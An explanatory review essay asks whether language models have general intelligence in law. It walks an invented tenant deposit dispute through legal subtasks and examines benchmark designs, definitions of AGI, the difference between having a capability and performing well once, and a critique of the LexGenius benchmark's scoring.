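# Whether language models have general intelligence in law, and what would show it

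## Legal work, language models and legal tests

"Legal general intelligence" means an artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability to do legal work at an expert's level across the whole profession. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups current uses by who relies on them. Judges use LLMs to sort incoming cases and draft documents, lawyers use them for research and contract review, and members of the public ask them what a statute means. Members of the public are the most exposed because they usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

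Corbo (2026) recounts in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing score on the American bar exam as early as 2023. How much this shows about its ability to do legal work in general depends on what that work consists of.

### One dispute, from the client's account to advice

Take an invented case. A tenant moves out of an apartment and the landlord keeps her whole deposit of $1,500, citing a stained carpet and the cost of repainting. Suppose that under the local statute a landlord has thirty days to return a deposit. The landlord may subtract the cost of damage "beyond ordinary wear", but only by sending the tenant an itemized list within the same thirty days. (Real rules vary from place to place.)

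The lawyer starts by establishing the facts, such as when the tenant handed back the keys, whether she has a dated photograph of the carpet from the day she moved in, and whether and when the landlord sent a list. The tenant's account will have gaps because she does not know which details matter.

The next step is spotting the issues, which means finding the legal questions in the story. The tenant sees only the question of who stained the carpet, but the lawyer sees at least three questions: whether the list came too late, whether faded paint counts as damage, and whether a lease clause that lets the landlord keep the deposit "for any cleaning" is enforceable.

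Finding authority means locating the statute and the court decisions that bear on those questions. The lawyer then has to interpret them, because "ordinary wear" has no numerical threshold and the thirty days might run from the end of the lease or from the return of the keys. Applying the law means comparing the facts with the rule. If the keys came back on March 1 and the landlord sent the list on April 9, thirty-nine days had passed.

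Drafting turns this into a letter that demands the money and sets a date. Advising is a different task, because the client wants to know what to do as well as what the law is. A good claim for $1,500 may not be worth a filing fee and a day in court, and she may care more about a reference from the landlord than the money.

Each of these is a legal subtask, a piece of legal work that can be separated from the others, but the subtasks are not independent. If the keys were actually returned on March 15, the list arrived after twenty-five days and was on time, so a letter that relies on the earlier date is bad even if it is well drafted.

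American law schools teach the middle part of this sequence under the acronym IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for LLMs, sets out the steps. The lawyer identifies the legal issue in a set of facts and then the rules that govern it. Application consists of picking out the facts that matter most to the rule and working out how they affect the result. The conclusion states the legal outcome. For the carpet it would run roughly as follows:

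- **Issue:** has the landlord lost the right to subtract the cost of the carpet?
- **Rule:** a landlord may subtract only after sending an itemized list within thirty days.
- **Application:** the keys came back on March 1 and the list went out on April 9, nine days late.
- **Conclusion:** the landlord has lost the right.

IRAC starts after someone has established the facts and stops before anyone drafts a letter or advises the client. *LegalBench* (2022), an earlier prototype, describes IRAC as pervasive in the American legal system but notes that traditional legal reasoning is only a subset of what lawyers do. The 2023 version has two categories outside the four steps, interpretation and "rhetorical understanding". IRAC's omissions matter because test designers increasingly rely on the scheme. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) lists IRAC-style benchmarks for scenario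 analysis, patent decisions and tax penalties, along with prompting methods that follow the same steps.

How lawyers find and apply authority also differs from country to country. In a statute-based system, such as China's or Germany's, the lawyer starts from a code. The textbook form of argument there is the syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes this as a pattern for prompting LLMs. In a precedent-based system, such as that of the United States or England, past decisions are themselves a source of law, and lower courts must follow higher ones. Much of the argument is then about whether an old case resembles the new one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) describes drawing analogies to some precedents and distinguishing others as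 a cornerstone of American practice. Suppose an appeals court once treated a wine stain as ordinary wear. The tenant's lawyer argues that a coffee stain is similar. The landlord's lawyer replies that the earlier tenant had lived there for ten years and this one for eight months.

The two systems differ mainly in emphasis, since American lawyers work from statutes every day and Chinese courts do look at earlier cases. But a model that reliably matches facts to articles of a code has not shown that it can distinguish a precedent, and many legal benchmarks cover only one country's law.

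### Models, agents and benchmarks

An LLM acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next piece of a text, and further training makes it useful for answering requests. Unless the prompt includes the lease and the statute, the model's answer about the deposit depends on what it retained from training. One well-known failure is hallucination, in which the model produces fluent text with invented facts or law. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite more than 120 documented cases of fabricated citations and law, which they regard as the conspicuous failures. A real case cited for something it does not hold is harder to notice.

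An LLM agent is an LLM that works in a loop with software tools. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or opening a file, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. An agent handling the deposit dispute could open the lease, look up the statute, count the days and save a draft letter. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese test for such systems, built around 17 collections of legal material. The distinction between a model and an agent matters for any claim about ability, because an LLM that gets a rule wrong from memory may get it right once it can search.

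A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing systems. It can test a model on its own, a product built around a model, or a person working with a model. Guha and colleagues point out that a benchmark is informative only about the tasks it contains. Even for a single task, the choice of questions can change the result a great deal. They give the example of a legal research tool from the publisher Thomson Reuters. Academic researchers found hallucinations in 33% of their test queries, and the company responded that its internal testing had found an error rate of 10%. Different questions may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot check because the company did not publish how it had built its test.

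### Three forms of legal test

The simplest form of test is multiple choice. Corbo describes the best-known example, the Multistate Bar Examination, which has 200 questions and takes up one day of the usual two-day American bar exam. A computer compares each chosen letter with the key, so scoring takes little effort and leaves no room for dispute. Random guessing among four options earns 25% on average, so a score of 40% is only 15 percentage points above chance.

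The format also gives the candidate facts they would otherwise have to think of asking for. A question on the deposit, for example, would state the date of the keys and the date of the list. The letter also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Hu and colleagues warn that a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps.

In an open-answer test the model replies in its own words, which makes the reply harder to grade. ROUGE, a common automatic method, measures how many words the reply shares with a reference answer. It is a poor fit for law because "the landlord may keep the deposit" and "the landlord may not keep the deposit" share almost every word. *LegalScope* (2026) also uses reference answers for its exam questions, but its evaluator compares the issues, the governing rules, the use of the facts, the exceptions and the conclusion rather than the wording.

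Other designers use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a grader checks the answer. *PLawBench* (2026), from Alibaba and several universities, takes this approach to scenarios from legal practice. A rubric for the deposit letter might include these items:

- It gives the thirty-day deadline correctly.
- It counts thirty-nine days from the return of the keys.
- It deals with the cleaning clause in the lease.
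- It cites no authority that does not exist.

There are two ways to total the results, and they can give very different figures. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the answers meet. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion. If a model writes ten letters and each misses one criterion out of ten, its criterion pass rate is 90% and its all-pass rate is zero. Which figure matters more depends on whether the letters miss minor points of style or something essential, such as the deadline.

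Graders using a rubric can credit only what its writers thought of. Experts must also write the criteria by hand, which Hu and colleagues see as an obstacle to large-scale use. On some questions, lawyers have no agreed standard to write down. Guha and colleagues note, for example, that there is no accepted measure of what makes a contract good.

A complete assignment is the kind of test closest to a lawyer's daily work. The system receives a folder of files and an instruction like one a partner might give a junior colleague. For the deposit dispute, the folder could hold the lease, forty emails, some photographs and a bank statement, and the instruction could be to write a letter to the landlord and a note of advice to the client. No one has selected the facts in advance. Two emails may give different dates for the handover of the keys, and half the files may be irrelevant. Such tests are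 expensive to build and slow to grade. *CaseGen* (2025) is a partial version of this kind of test. It follows a case from prosecution to judgment, with separate tasks for drafting the defense statement, the facts of the trial, the legal reasoning and the result.

Paying lawyers to grade long answers is expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, an LLM that grades other models' answers. *LegalOne* (2026), for instance, replaced ROUGE, which counts shared words, with a judge from Alibaba's Qwen3 family when it scored generated legal text. This is surely an improvement, but the score now depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

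The obvious check on an LLM grader is to have a lawyer grade some of the same material. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) did this with passages from ten European Court of Human Rights cases. It used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare the ratings of three LLMs with those of one legal expert. Ten cases and one expert make a small sample. Many benchmarks would also need their own check, since an LLM that grades one kind of answer well may grade another badly. Guha and colleagues hold that automated grading in law always requires human evaluation of its validity and bias.

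Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can spoil all three forms of test. It can happen unintentionally, when someone posts a benchmark online and a developer later collects it with other web text to train a model. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Law is particularly exposed because old exam questions circulate with sample answers and courts publish their judgments, including the outcomes. Test designers can write new questions or keep their questions secret. But outsiders cannot inspect a secret test for errors, and, as Guha and colleagues observe, an organization that publishes its questions must write new ones for the next round.

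### How "legal general intelligence" entered the literature

The idea of general intelligence in law is older than the phrase. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) borrowed the scale of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 4, a system works on its own, but only within a limited legal domain. Above Level 4, it works on its own across all of law. The paper also had to deal with the lack of a standard list of legal domains, which is still a problem. Admiralty law could count as a domain, and so could legal research if the field is divided by type of task.

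Companies then began using the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In *Preparing for Legal Super Intelligence*, written for Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, Pereyra (2025) invited lawyers to send in questions about "legal AGI". Another company, Norm Ai, presents its research under the name "The Legal AGI Lab". Both companies have a commercial interest in the idea.

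The title of *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, December 2025), a Chinese benchmark, includes the phrase "legal general intelligence". The paper cites two earlier papers when it defines the phrase, but neither is a study of general ability. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could decide coverage questions under two health insurance policies, and left other areas of law to future work. *LawGPT* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generated training data for small models and tested them on four tasks, two of which involved predicting prison terms. It does not use the phrase. The term therefore seems to have entered the research literature with a benchmark but little earlier theory.

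That leaves open whether LLMs have general legal capability, meaning ability that holds across all legal work, including the parts nobody has tested. It also leaves open what evidence would be enough to show such capability.

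## What "general intelligence" can mean within one profession

Researchers use "general intelligence" in at least four senses: competence at many tasks, the range of abilities of an educated adult, a single ability behind many test scores, and skill at learning new things from little experience. A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used rival definitions to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human psychology and learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that AI had replaced labor. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025,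 so the disagreement between the definitions matters more than the individual verdicts.

### Four definitions applied to law

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known form of the breadth definition, the "Levels of AGI", in *Position* (2023). The levels rate a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A "Competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The comparison group includes only adults who have the skill in question.

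In law, the choice of comparison group can greatly change the result. Most lawyers have never drafted a patent claim, so a model might beat the median lawyer at it and still be worse than nearly every patent attorney. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count, how many a system must master and whether any are compulsory. A model could beat the median practitioner on nine legal subtasks out of ten, and so do well on "most tasks", but be unable to get the facts out of a client. In the deposit dispute, it would never find out when the tenant returned the keys, and would write a letter based on the wrong date. Morris and colleagues do require a general system to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help, which would catch some failures of this kind.

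*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, such as reading and writing, working memory and on-the-spot reasoning, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper recommends reporting all ten scores along with the total, because a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia.

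This definition leaves out legal expertise on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues measure cognitive abilities rather than specialized know-how, and their standard is one educated person, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. A system could score 100% without being able to practice law. The psychological theory itself can include professional expertise. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities, which separates domain-specific knowledge from general knowledge. Someone could adapt the method to law by replacing the educated adult with a competent lawyer, but they would need a list of legal abilities similarly based on test results. A list drawn up by a committee of experts would be a weaker foundation.

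One of their criticisms of current AI is also weaker when applied to law. They regard a model's reliance on search as a workaround that hides poor recall, but a lawyer is supposed to look up a statute rather than risk quoting it from memory. Their worry about long-term memory is more relevant to law, since a lawsuit can last for years and the lawyer has to remember what the client said at the start.

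Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists often use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain this. In law, general intelligence in this sense would mean that models that are good at spotting issues also tend to be good at interpreting statutes and at drafting.

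A positive correlation between models' scores on different legal tests does not show how good any of the models are. Twenty models could all be bad at legal work and their scores could still rise together. Krakauer also distinguishes the correlation from the further idea that one mental capacity causes it. Legal scores might rise together simply because every legal test requires careful reading.

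Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects test scores as a measure of intelligence, arguing that developers can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions about deposits correctly, one after training on a million deposit cases and the other after reading the statute and twenty decisions. By Chollet's measure, the second is far more intelligent.

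This also explains why passing the bar exam means more for a person than for a model. Chollet argues that because nobody is born knowing how to play chess, a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which they can also apply to other tasks. The same inference works for a law graduate, but not for a system that reached its score in another way. A legal test in Chollet's spirit would give models an unfamiliar legal code, perhaps one invented by the testers, and measure how many worked cases they needed before they could apply it.

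A client might want only a correct letter and not care how much data went into it. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants. Legal tasks change, however, because legislatures amend statutes and courts overrule decisions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right for law, since someone who learns quickly but has not yet learned any law can't advise the tenant.

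### General across what?

The word "general" is ambiguous in another way. Psychologists call an ability domain-general when it is useful in many domains, as working memory is in chess, cooking and contract drafting. The claim that LLMs have general intelligence in law is about ability across the whole of one domain. A person with an excellent memory and no knowledge of procedure has a domain-general ability but could not handle all legal work. Conversely, a system might in principle handle all legal work with a thousand separately trained parts that had no ability in common.

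One might therefore say that "general intelligence in law" is a contradiction, since anything confined to one profession is specialized by definition. Morris and colleagues' table of levels gives this view some support. Its column for "narrow" systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, includes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, even though AlphaFold outperforms the world's top scientists. A system that did only legal work might belong there too.

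Generality is always relative to a scope. Chollet applies the word "general" to the tasks that fit within human experience, and he concedes that this is general only in a limited sense. He uses "broad generalization", or flexibility, for human-level ability in one broad field of activity, such as household tasks or driving. Law would fit that description well.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a notation that makes the scope explicit:

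$$f|_A \approx g$$

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the ability, and *A* is the set of inputs on which the model reliably shows that ability. If *g* is giving correct legal advice and *A* contains only deposit disputes in one state, the claim is modest. The claim becomes more general as *A* expands to include all leases, then all contracts, and eventually all legal work.

"General intelligence in law" is a coherent phrase, but by the same reasoning so is "general intelligence in parking fines." The legal version is interesting only because legal tasks are so varied and include disputes that neither the model nor its developers have seen before.

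Law also has no clear boundary with other subjects. The deposit case depends partly on how fast carpets wear out, a patent case may depend on chemistry, and a custody case depends on what is good for a particular child. A system that could handle all of these would need to know a great deal about the world, so it seems unlikely that it could be general in law and incompetent at everything else.

### Whether lawyers reason differently from other people

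The four definitions assume that there is some legal ability to be general about. Legal scholars disagree on whether it is anything distinct.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two American law professors, argue in their 2008 book *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* that lawyers and judges reason as everyone does. When an authority has laid down a rule, the judge works out what the rule-maker meant and deduces the result. When no rule settles the matter, the judge relies on ordinary moral and factual judgment. They are skeptical of analogy as a special legal method. For example, a judge deciding whether a coffee stain on a carpet is ordinary wear might compare it to a wine stain that an earlier decision treated as ordinary wear. In their view, either the earlier decision stands for a rule, such as "small spills are ordinary wear", and the result follows by deduction, or the judge is deciding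 afresh who ought to pay for the carpet.

In their 2017 article *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer and the psychologist and law professor Barbara Spellman defend legal analogy. They draw on research showing that experts notice different similarities than novices do. On their view, legal training changes which similarities a person notices. A layperson may compare the two stains by color or size, while a housing lawyer sees directly, without first stating a rule, that both are accidents of normal daily life.

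Part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. Both sides can agree that lawyers know things other people don't and must often follow a rule they think produces a bad result. The two sides disagree about whether experience also gives lawyers a skill beyond knowing the rules and having ordinary good sense.

The first view implies that LLMs need no special legal faculty. A model that reads accurately, draws valid inferences and has sound moral and practical judgment should be able to do legal reasoning when given the relevant law. Progress in general-purpose models should then carry over to law, and specialized legal training should help mainly by supplying knowledge. The second view implies that a strong general model could have the statute and all the decisions in its prompt and still pick the wrong precedent, because it lacks the skill that legal training develops. LLMs could still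 acquire that skill, since their training data may contain more decisions than any lawyer could read.

The second view also makes *general* legal intelligence harder to believe in. If expertise comes from experience with particular kinds of case, it may not carry over to others. A lawyer who has spent ten years on housing disputes may have learned little about which resemblances matter in tax. There could then be many legal abilities instead of one. Generality across law is easier to believe in under the view that denies a distinct legal ability.

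One way to compare a general model with a legally trained one would be to give both the same complete set of authorities and ask each which precedent is closest. If the legally trained model still did better, its advantage could not come just from knowing the sources.

### Having a capability and performing well once

Deciding whether a model has general intelligence in law requires an account of what it is for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin give a philosophical one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has a capability to do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same account.

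They develop it with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, so he has to succeed over a range of cases to show the ability. If he fails in a dark room, he may still have the ability, because the lighting has nothing to do with what he knows. Even if he gets every vase right, he may have memorized the labels, or be sorting the vases by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be shabby.

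All three problems arise in law. One good deposit letter proves little about a model's ability, and a bad one may result from a badly worded prompt. A model that always sides with the tenant will score 90% on a test in which tenants win nine cases out of ten. Harding and Sharadin describe a real case of this third problem. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

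The contrast between Kevin's knowledge and his results in a dark room is an example of the distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her, and a model may fail a test because of the format in which it has to answer. The book also warns against reading human-like qualities into a model's output too easily, and against the opposite error of holding models to standards that humans would not meet.

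This defense of a failed model is of limited use to a legal user. If the model gives the right deadline only when an engineer words the request in a particular way, it may have the competence, but the tenant will not benefit from it. Tests therefore need to include prompts like those real users write.

It also matters which system has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify an LLM with its core mathematical function and treat the prompt and text-generation settings as test conditions. They think it is better to speak of a new model when the surrounding software becomes complex enough, so a result for an LLM does not automatically apply to an agent built around it.

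Some machine-learning researchers use "capability" much more loosely. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), accuracy is the chance that a model answers correctly in one attempt, while capability concerns whether a correct answer is among the responses it can produce at all. If the chance of success on a question is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

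$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that gets a legal question right only 5% of the time has about a 99.4% chance of getting it right at least once in a hundred attempts. In mathematics this can be useful, because a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. But the tenant would have a hundred letters and no way of telling which to send. Mik (2024) observes in *Caveat Lector* that many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer, so even an expert may be unable to sort the attempts into right and wrong.

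A single pass rate can hide the difference between these two notions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model can no longer do from tasks that it still does on some attempts. The same split works for law. Suppose two invented models each attempt ten legal tasks four times and succeed in 24 of the 40 attempts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
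| Overall pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Tasks solved on all four attempts | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Model B has the broader capability in the loose sense. A law firm would probably prefer Model A, because it could assign those six tasks to Model A and keep the other four for its staff. Someone would have to check all of Model B's work. Model A also has the better claim to breadth on Harding and Sharadin's account, which requires reliability.

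### Ability, license and responsibility

Some writers think legal intelligence involves more than doing legal tasks well. Liu and colleagues, who built the *LexGenius* benchmark, also ask whether AI "can participate in the normative structure of legal systems". Their definition includes making judgments that bind people.

Much of what lawyers and judges write is meant to have an effect as well as to be accurate. A demand letter may start a deadline, and a judgment ends a dispute. Mik makes a related complaint that people who equate legal work with generating text ignore why lawyers produce it.

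A judgment's binding force comes from the judge's office. If a retired judge writes a better opinion on a case than the sitting judge does, the sitting judge's opinion still decides it. Even a poorly reasoned judgment binds the parties until a higher court reverses it. Binding force is therefore not part of legal intelligence, since a judge does not become less intelligent by retiring.

A license to practice law is both evidence of ability and permission to use it. A law graduate who has not yet been admitted may write a better letter for the tenant than an admitted lawyer would. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do rather than by its deployment, partly to keep legal and social obstacles out of the definition. By that principle, a rule that bars software from representing clients does not show how well the software could represent them.

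Professional duties are harder to separate from ability. A lawyer has to keep the client's secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and refrain from misleading the court. Knowing when these duties apply and acting on them under pressure from the client are both skills that testers can examine in a model. But being subject to the duties is a matter of status, as is being accountable for mistakes. If a lawyer misses a deadline, the client can sue her and the bar can discipline her. With a model, the developer or the supervising lawyer would have to answer for the mistake.

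The institutional objection is therefore a good reason for caution about letting AI systems act as lawyers or judges, but it does not show that they lack legal ability, except where they fail to recognize or respect the duties that go with the work. Doing every legal task superbly would not by itself entitle a model to decide a case.

### Which lawyer sets the standard

Human lawyers specialize, so "as good as a lawyer" could refer to at least three different standards.

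A specialist is the easiest lawyer to match in breadth, though perhaps not in depth. A system that handled landlord and tenant disputes as well as the best housing lawyer in the state would be valuable, but nobody would call its ability general. A generalist, such as a small-town lawyer who handles wills, divorces, leases and minor crimes, covers more areas in less depth. Part of that lawyer's competence is recognizing when a case needs a specialist and referring it. A model that tried to answer everything would be worse at this than the generalist, even if it knew more law.

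No human being has the combined expertise of the whole legal profession. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the equivalent standard in their own definition, describing the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people as superhuman. Yet the literature on legal general intelligence tends to use the whole profession as its standard. Liu and colleagues, for instance, refer to the expertise of legal experts "across domains". A model could fall short of this standard because it is weak in admiralty law and still have a wider range than any lawyer, so falling short would not show that the model is less capable than lawyers.

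General legal capability must cover the whole profession, but how well a model must perform in each field is a separate choice. One reasonable standard would be to match the ordinary practitioner in each field, such as the median tax lawyer or the median criminal defense lawyer. No one person could meet that standard in every field, but it does not require a model to beat the best specialist everywhere.

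A company that sells legal AI has an interest in which standard people adopt. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, though that does not make it false. Aguilera Briones also points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side may use. In a legal comparison, access and effort include whether the lawyer has a library, a colleague to consult and a week to think.

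## A collection of tasks or a chain of connected steps

Handling the deposit dispute involves several legal subtasks, and the advice the tenant gets depends on how well they fit together. Anyone testing an LLM has to decide whether to score the subtasks separately or score the whole. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "legal general intelligence" to the research literature, argue strongly for looking at the whole, but their test mostly scores the subtasks separately.

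### The argument against a "stack of tasks"

In an appendix to the LexGenius paper, Liu and colleagues compare legal general intelligence to a chain of cooperating mental steps rather than a "stack of tasks". In their chain, a legal decision starts with the meaning of the statute and proceeds through picking out the relevant facts, applying the rule, judging the ethics of the result and checking it against precedent. Each later step uses the results of earlier ones.

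They complain that the overall accuracy figures in older benchmarks do not show where a model went wrong. A model that advises the tenant badly may have misread "ordinary wear" or counted the thirty days from the wrong date, and a developer would fix these faults differently. They also argue that legal ability lies in coordinating the parts, which adding up separate scores does not measure.

Separate scores can address the first of the two complaints because they show which abilities are weak, but addressing the second requires a test in which one step uses the result of another.

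LexGenius specifies the chain loosely. One passage of the appendix ends it with an assessment of social impact, another with precedent and a third with predicting the judgment. The test's seven main headings draw instead on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals that, in the version LexGenius uses, rises from remembering to creating. The taxonomy ranks kinds of thinking rather than listing the steps of a job in order.

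"Chain" is also a simplification. Zhang and Gray describe legal reasoning as a hierarchy, in which several facts support an intermediate conclusion and several of these conclusions bear on a legal issue. In the deposit dispute, whether the landlord's list came too late and whether the carpet was damaged are separate branches, and if the tenant wins on the first she may not need the second. Later steps still depend on earlier ones, since each branch rests on its own facts.

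### What LexGenius contains

LexGenius consists of 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law, each with four options and one right answer. It has seven dimensions, which divide into eleven tasks and then into twenty abilities. The "legal application" dimension, for instance, has one task with three abilities: analyzing cases, choosing and citing the right law, and integrating laws from different fields.

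Some questions come from recent exams, and an LLM rewrote those that had more than one right answer. An LLM also wrote new questions from recent court cases. Nine master's students in law then reviewed the questions, with two students scoring each one on a five-point scale and a third reviewing it if their scores differed widely. A question needed an average score of at least 4 to be kept.

The scoring is a series of averages:

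$$A=\frac{c}{q}\qquad T=\frac{A_1+\dots+A_a}{a}\qquad D=\frac{T_1+\dots+T_t}{t}$$

The ability score *A* is *c*/*q*, where *q* is the number of questions testing that ability and *c* is the number the model got right. The task score *T* is the average of the scores for the task's *a* abilities, and the dimension score *D* is the average of the scores for the dimension's *t* tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 46.8%, 53.0% and 37.9% on the three abilities under legal application, so its score for that dimension was 45.9%.

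This method gives some abilities more weight than others, regardless of how much each matters in practice. Interpreting a legal text in light of the lawmakers' intent makes up one fourteenth of the overall average. Grasping the details of judicial procedure makes up only one twenty-eighth, because its dimension contains more abilities.

Liu and colleagues published the final version in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They compared twelve models with six legal professionals. Across the seven dimensions, the professionals averaged about 88% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged about 64% (66% when averaged across the eleven tasks). All twelve models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and most were small even then, so the results are now more useful for judging the test than for judging what LLMs can do.

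### Whether the scores capture coordination

Each LexGenius question carries one ability label and counts only toward that ability. No question depends on the model's answer to another.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 cases, each with one question about the statute and one about applying it. The first model gets both questions right in 60 cases and both wrong in the other 40. The second also gets 60 questions of each kind right, but it gets both right in only 20 cases. The formulas would give both models 60% on both abilities, even though the first is far more useful to a client.

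A defender of the test could fairly reply that a single question can require coordination, since a model applying the law has to read the rule, sort the facts and draw a conclusion. Of the abilities tested, integrating laws from different fields probably comes closest to the kind of coordination at issue. No model scored above 39% on it, while the professionals scored 89% and random guessing would score 25%.

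The models also rank differently on the integration questions than they do overall. LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weakest model overall, scored 31%, while the much stronger Qwen3-8B scored 25%. Integration may be a separate ability that the other questions don't measure, but luck strongly affects rankings this close to the guessing level, so the scores can't show whether it is. Either way, integration makes up less than 5% of the overall average.

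Elsewhere, the models rank in nearly the same order whatever the test measures. In Liu and colleagues' published scores, legal understanding and legal ethics correlate at about 0.96 across the twelve models, and legal application and "law and society" correlate at about 0.91. These scores are hard to reconcile with their report that most correlations are low, which they take as evidence that their categories are independent.

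Similar rankings across dimensions do not show that the abilities work together within a case, since a large model tends to beat a small one at almost everything. They also make the scores less useful for diagnosis, because the scores then show which kinds of question are hard for all the models but relatively little about the weaknesses of any one model.

Another prompt told the models to think step by step, and eleven of the twelve averages moved by less than one percentage point. The prompt still allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the graders saw no intermediate steps. The test therefore can't show at which stage a model failed on a given question, which was the original complaint about other benchmarks.

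An LLM wrote the ethics questions, which cover what Liu and colleagues call "soft intelligence", including conflicts between law and morality and the social effects of enforcing a law. Each question has one right answer, and the reviewers scored each on whether its answer was unique. Requiring a single right answer makes sense for an exam, but it tends to exclude dilemmas on which good lawyers disagree.

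The paper lists ethics among the areas where models fall particularly short of people, but in its results DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the professionals on ethics than on any other dimension. It trailed them by 14 points on ethics and by 43 on legal application. The gap on ethics may be smaller because models can easily recognize the answer that another model would pick as right.

The human baseline is also limited. Liu and colleagues give few details about the six professionals, such as which fields they practiced in or whether they could look things up. Every human score for an ability is a multiple of 1/135, which suggests that the professionals gave about 135 answers per ability, while the models were given more than 400 questions per ability on average. The professionals' lowest score was 79%, for court procedure in different jurisdictions, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%. The comparison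 supports the claim that these six professionals did much better overall on this exam than the models of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the legal profession as a whole.

### What separate tasks are good for

LexGenius is a task battery, meaning a set of separate tests whose scores researchers report side by side or average. Batteries have real advantages.

Because the questions are short, one test can cover civil, criminal, commercial and administrative law. A second laboratory can also repeat the test by putting the same questions to the same model and checking the answers against the same key.

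Separate scores can also show where a model is weak. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 extracted formal information, such as dates and parties, with more than 97% accuracy. Accuracy in legal reasoning was below 40% across the models. A single grade for the finished ruling would have hidden this contrast. The models are from 2025, so the example is useful here for its method.

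The least obvious advantage of a battery is that it doesn't have to depend on one theory of legal thought. If only the conclusion is scored, any sound route to it can earn the marks. Scoring a chain requires deciding what the steps are and their order, and legal scholars disagree about that. For example, a test that required a rule before any comparison would take marks off the experienced lawyer Schauer and Spellman describe, who sees the likeness directly.

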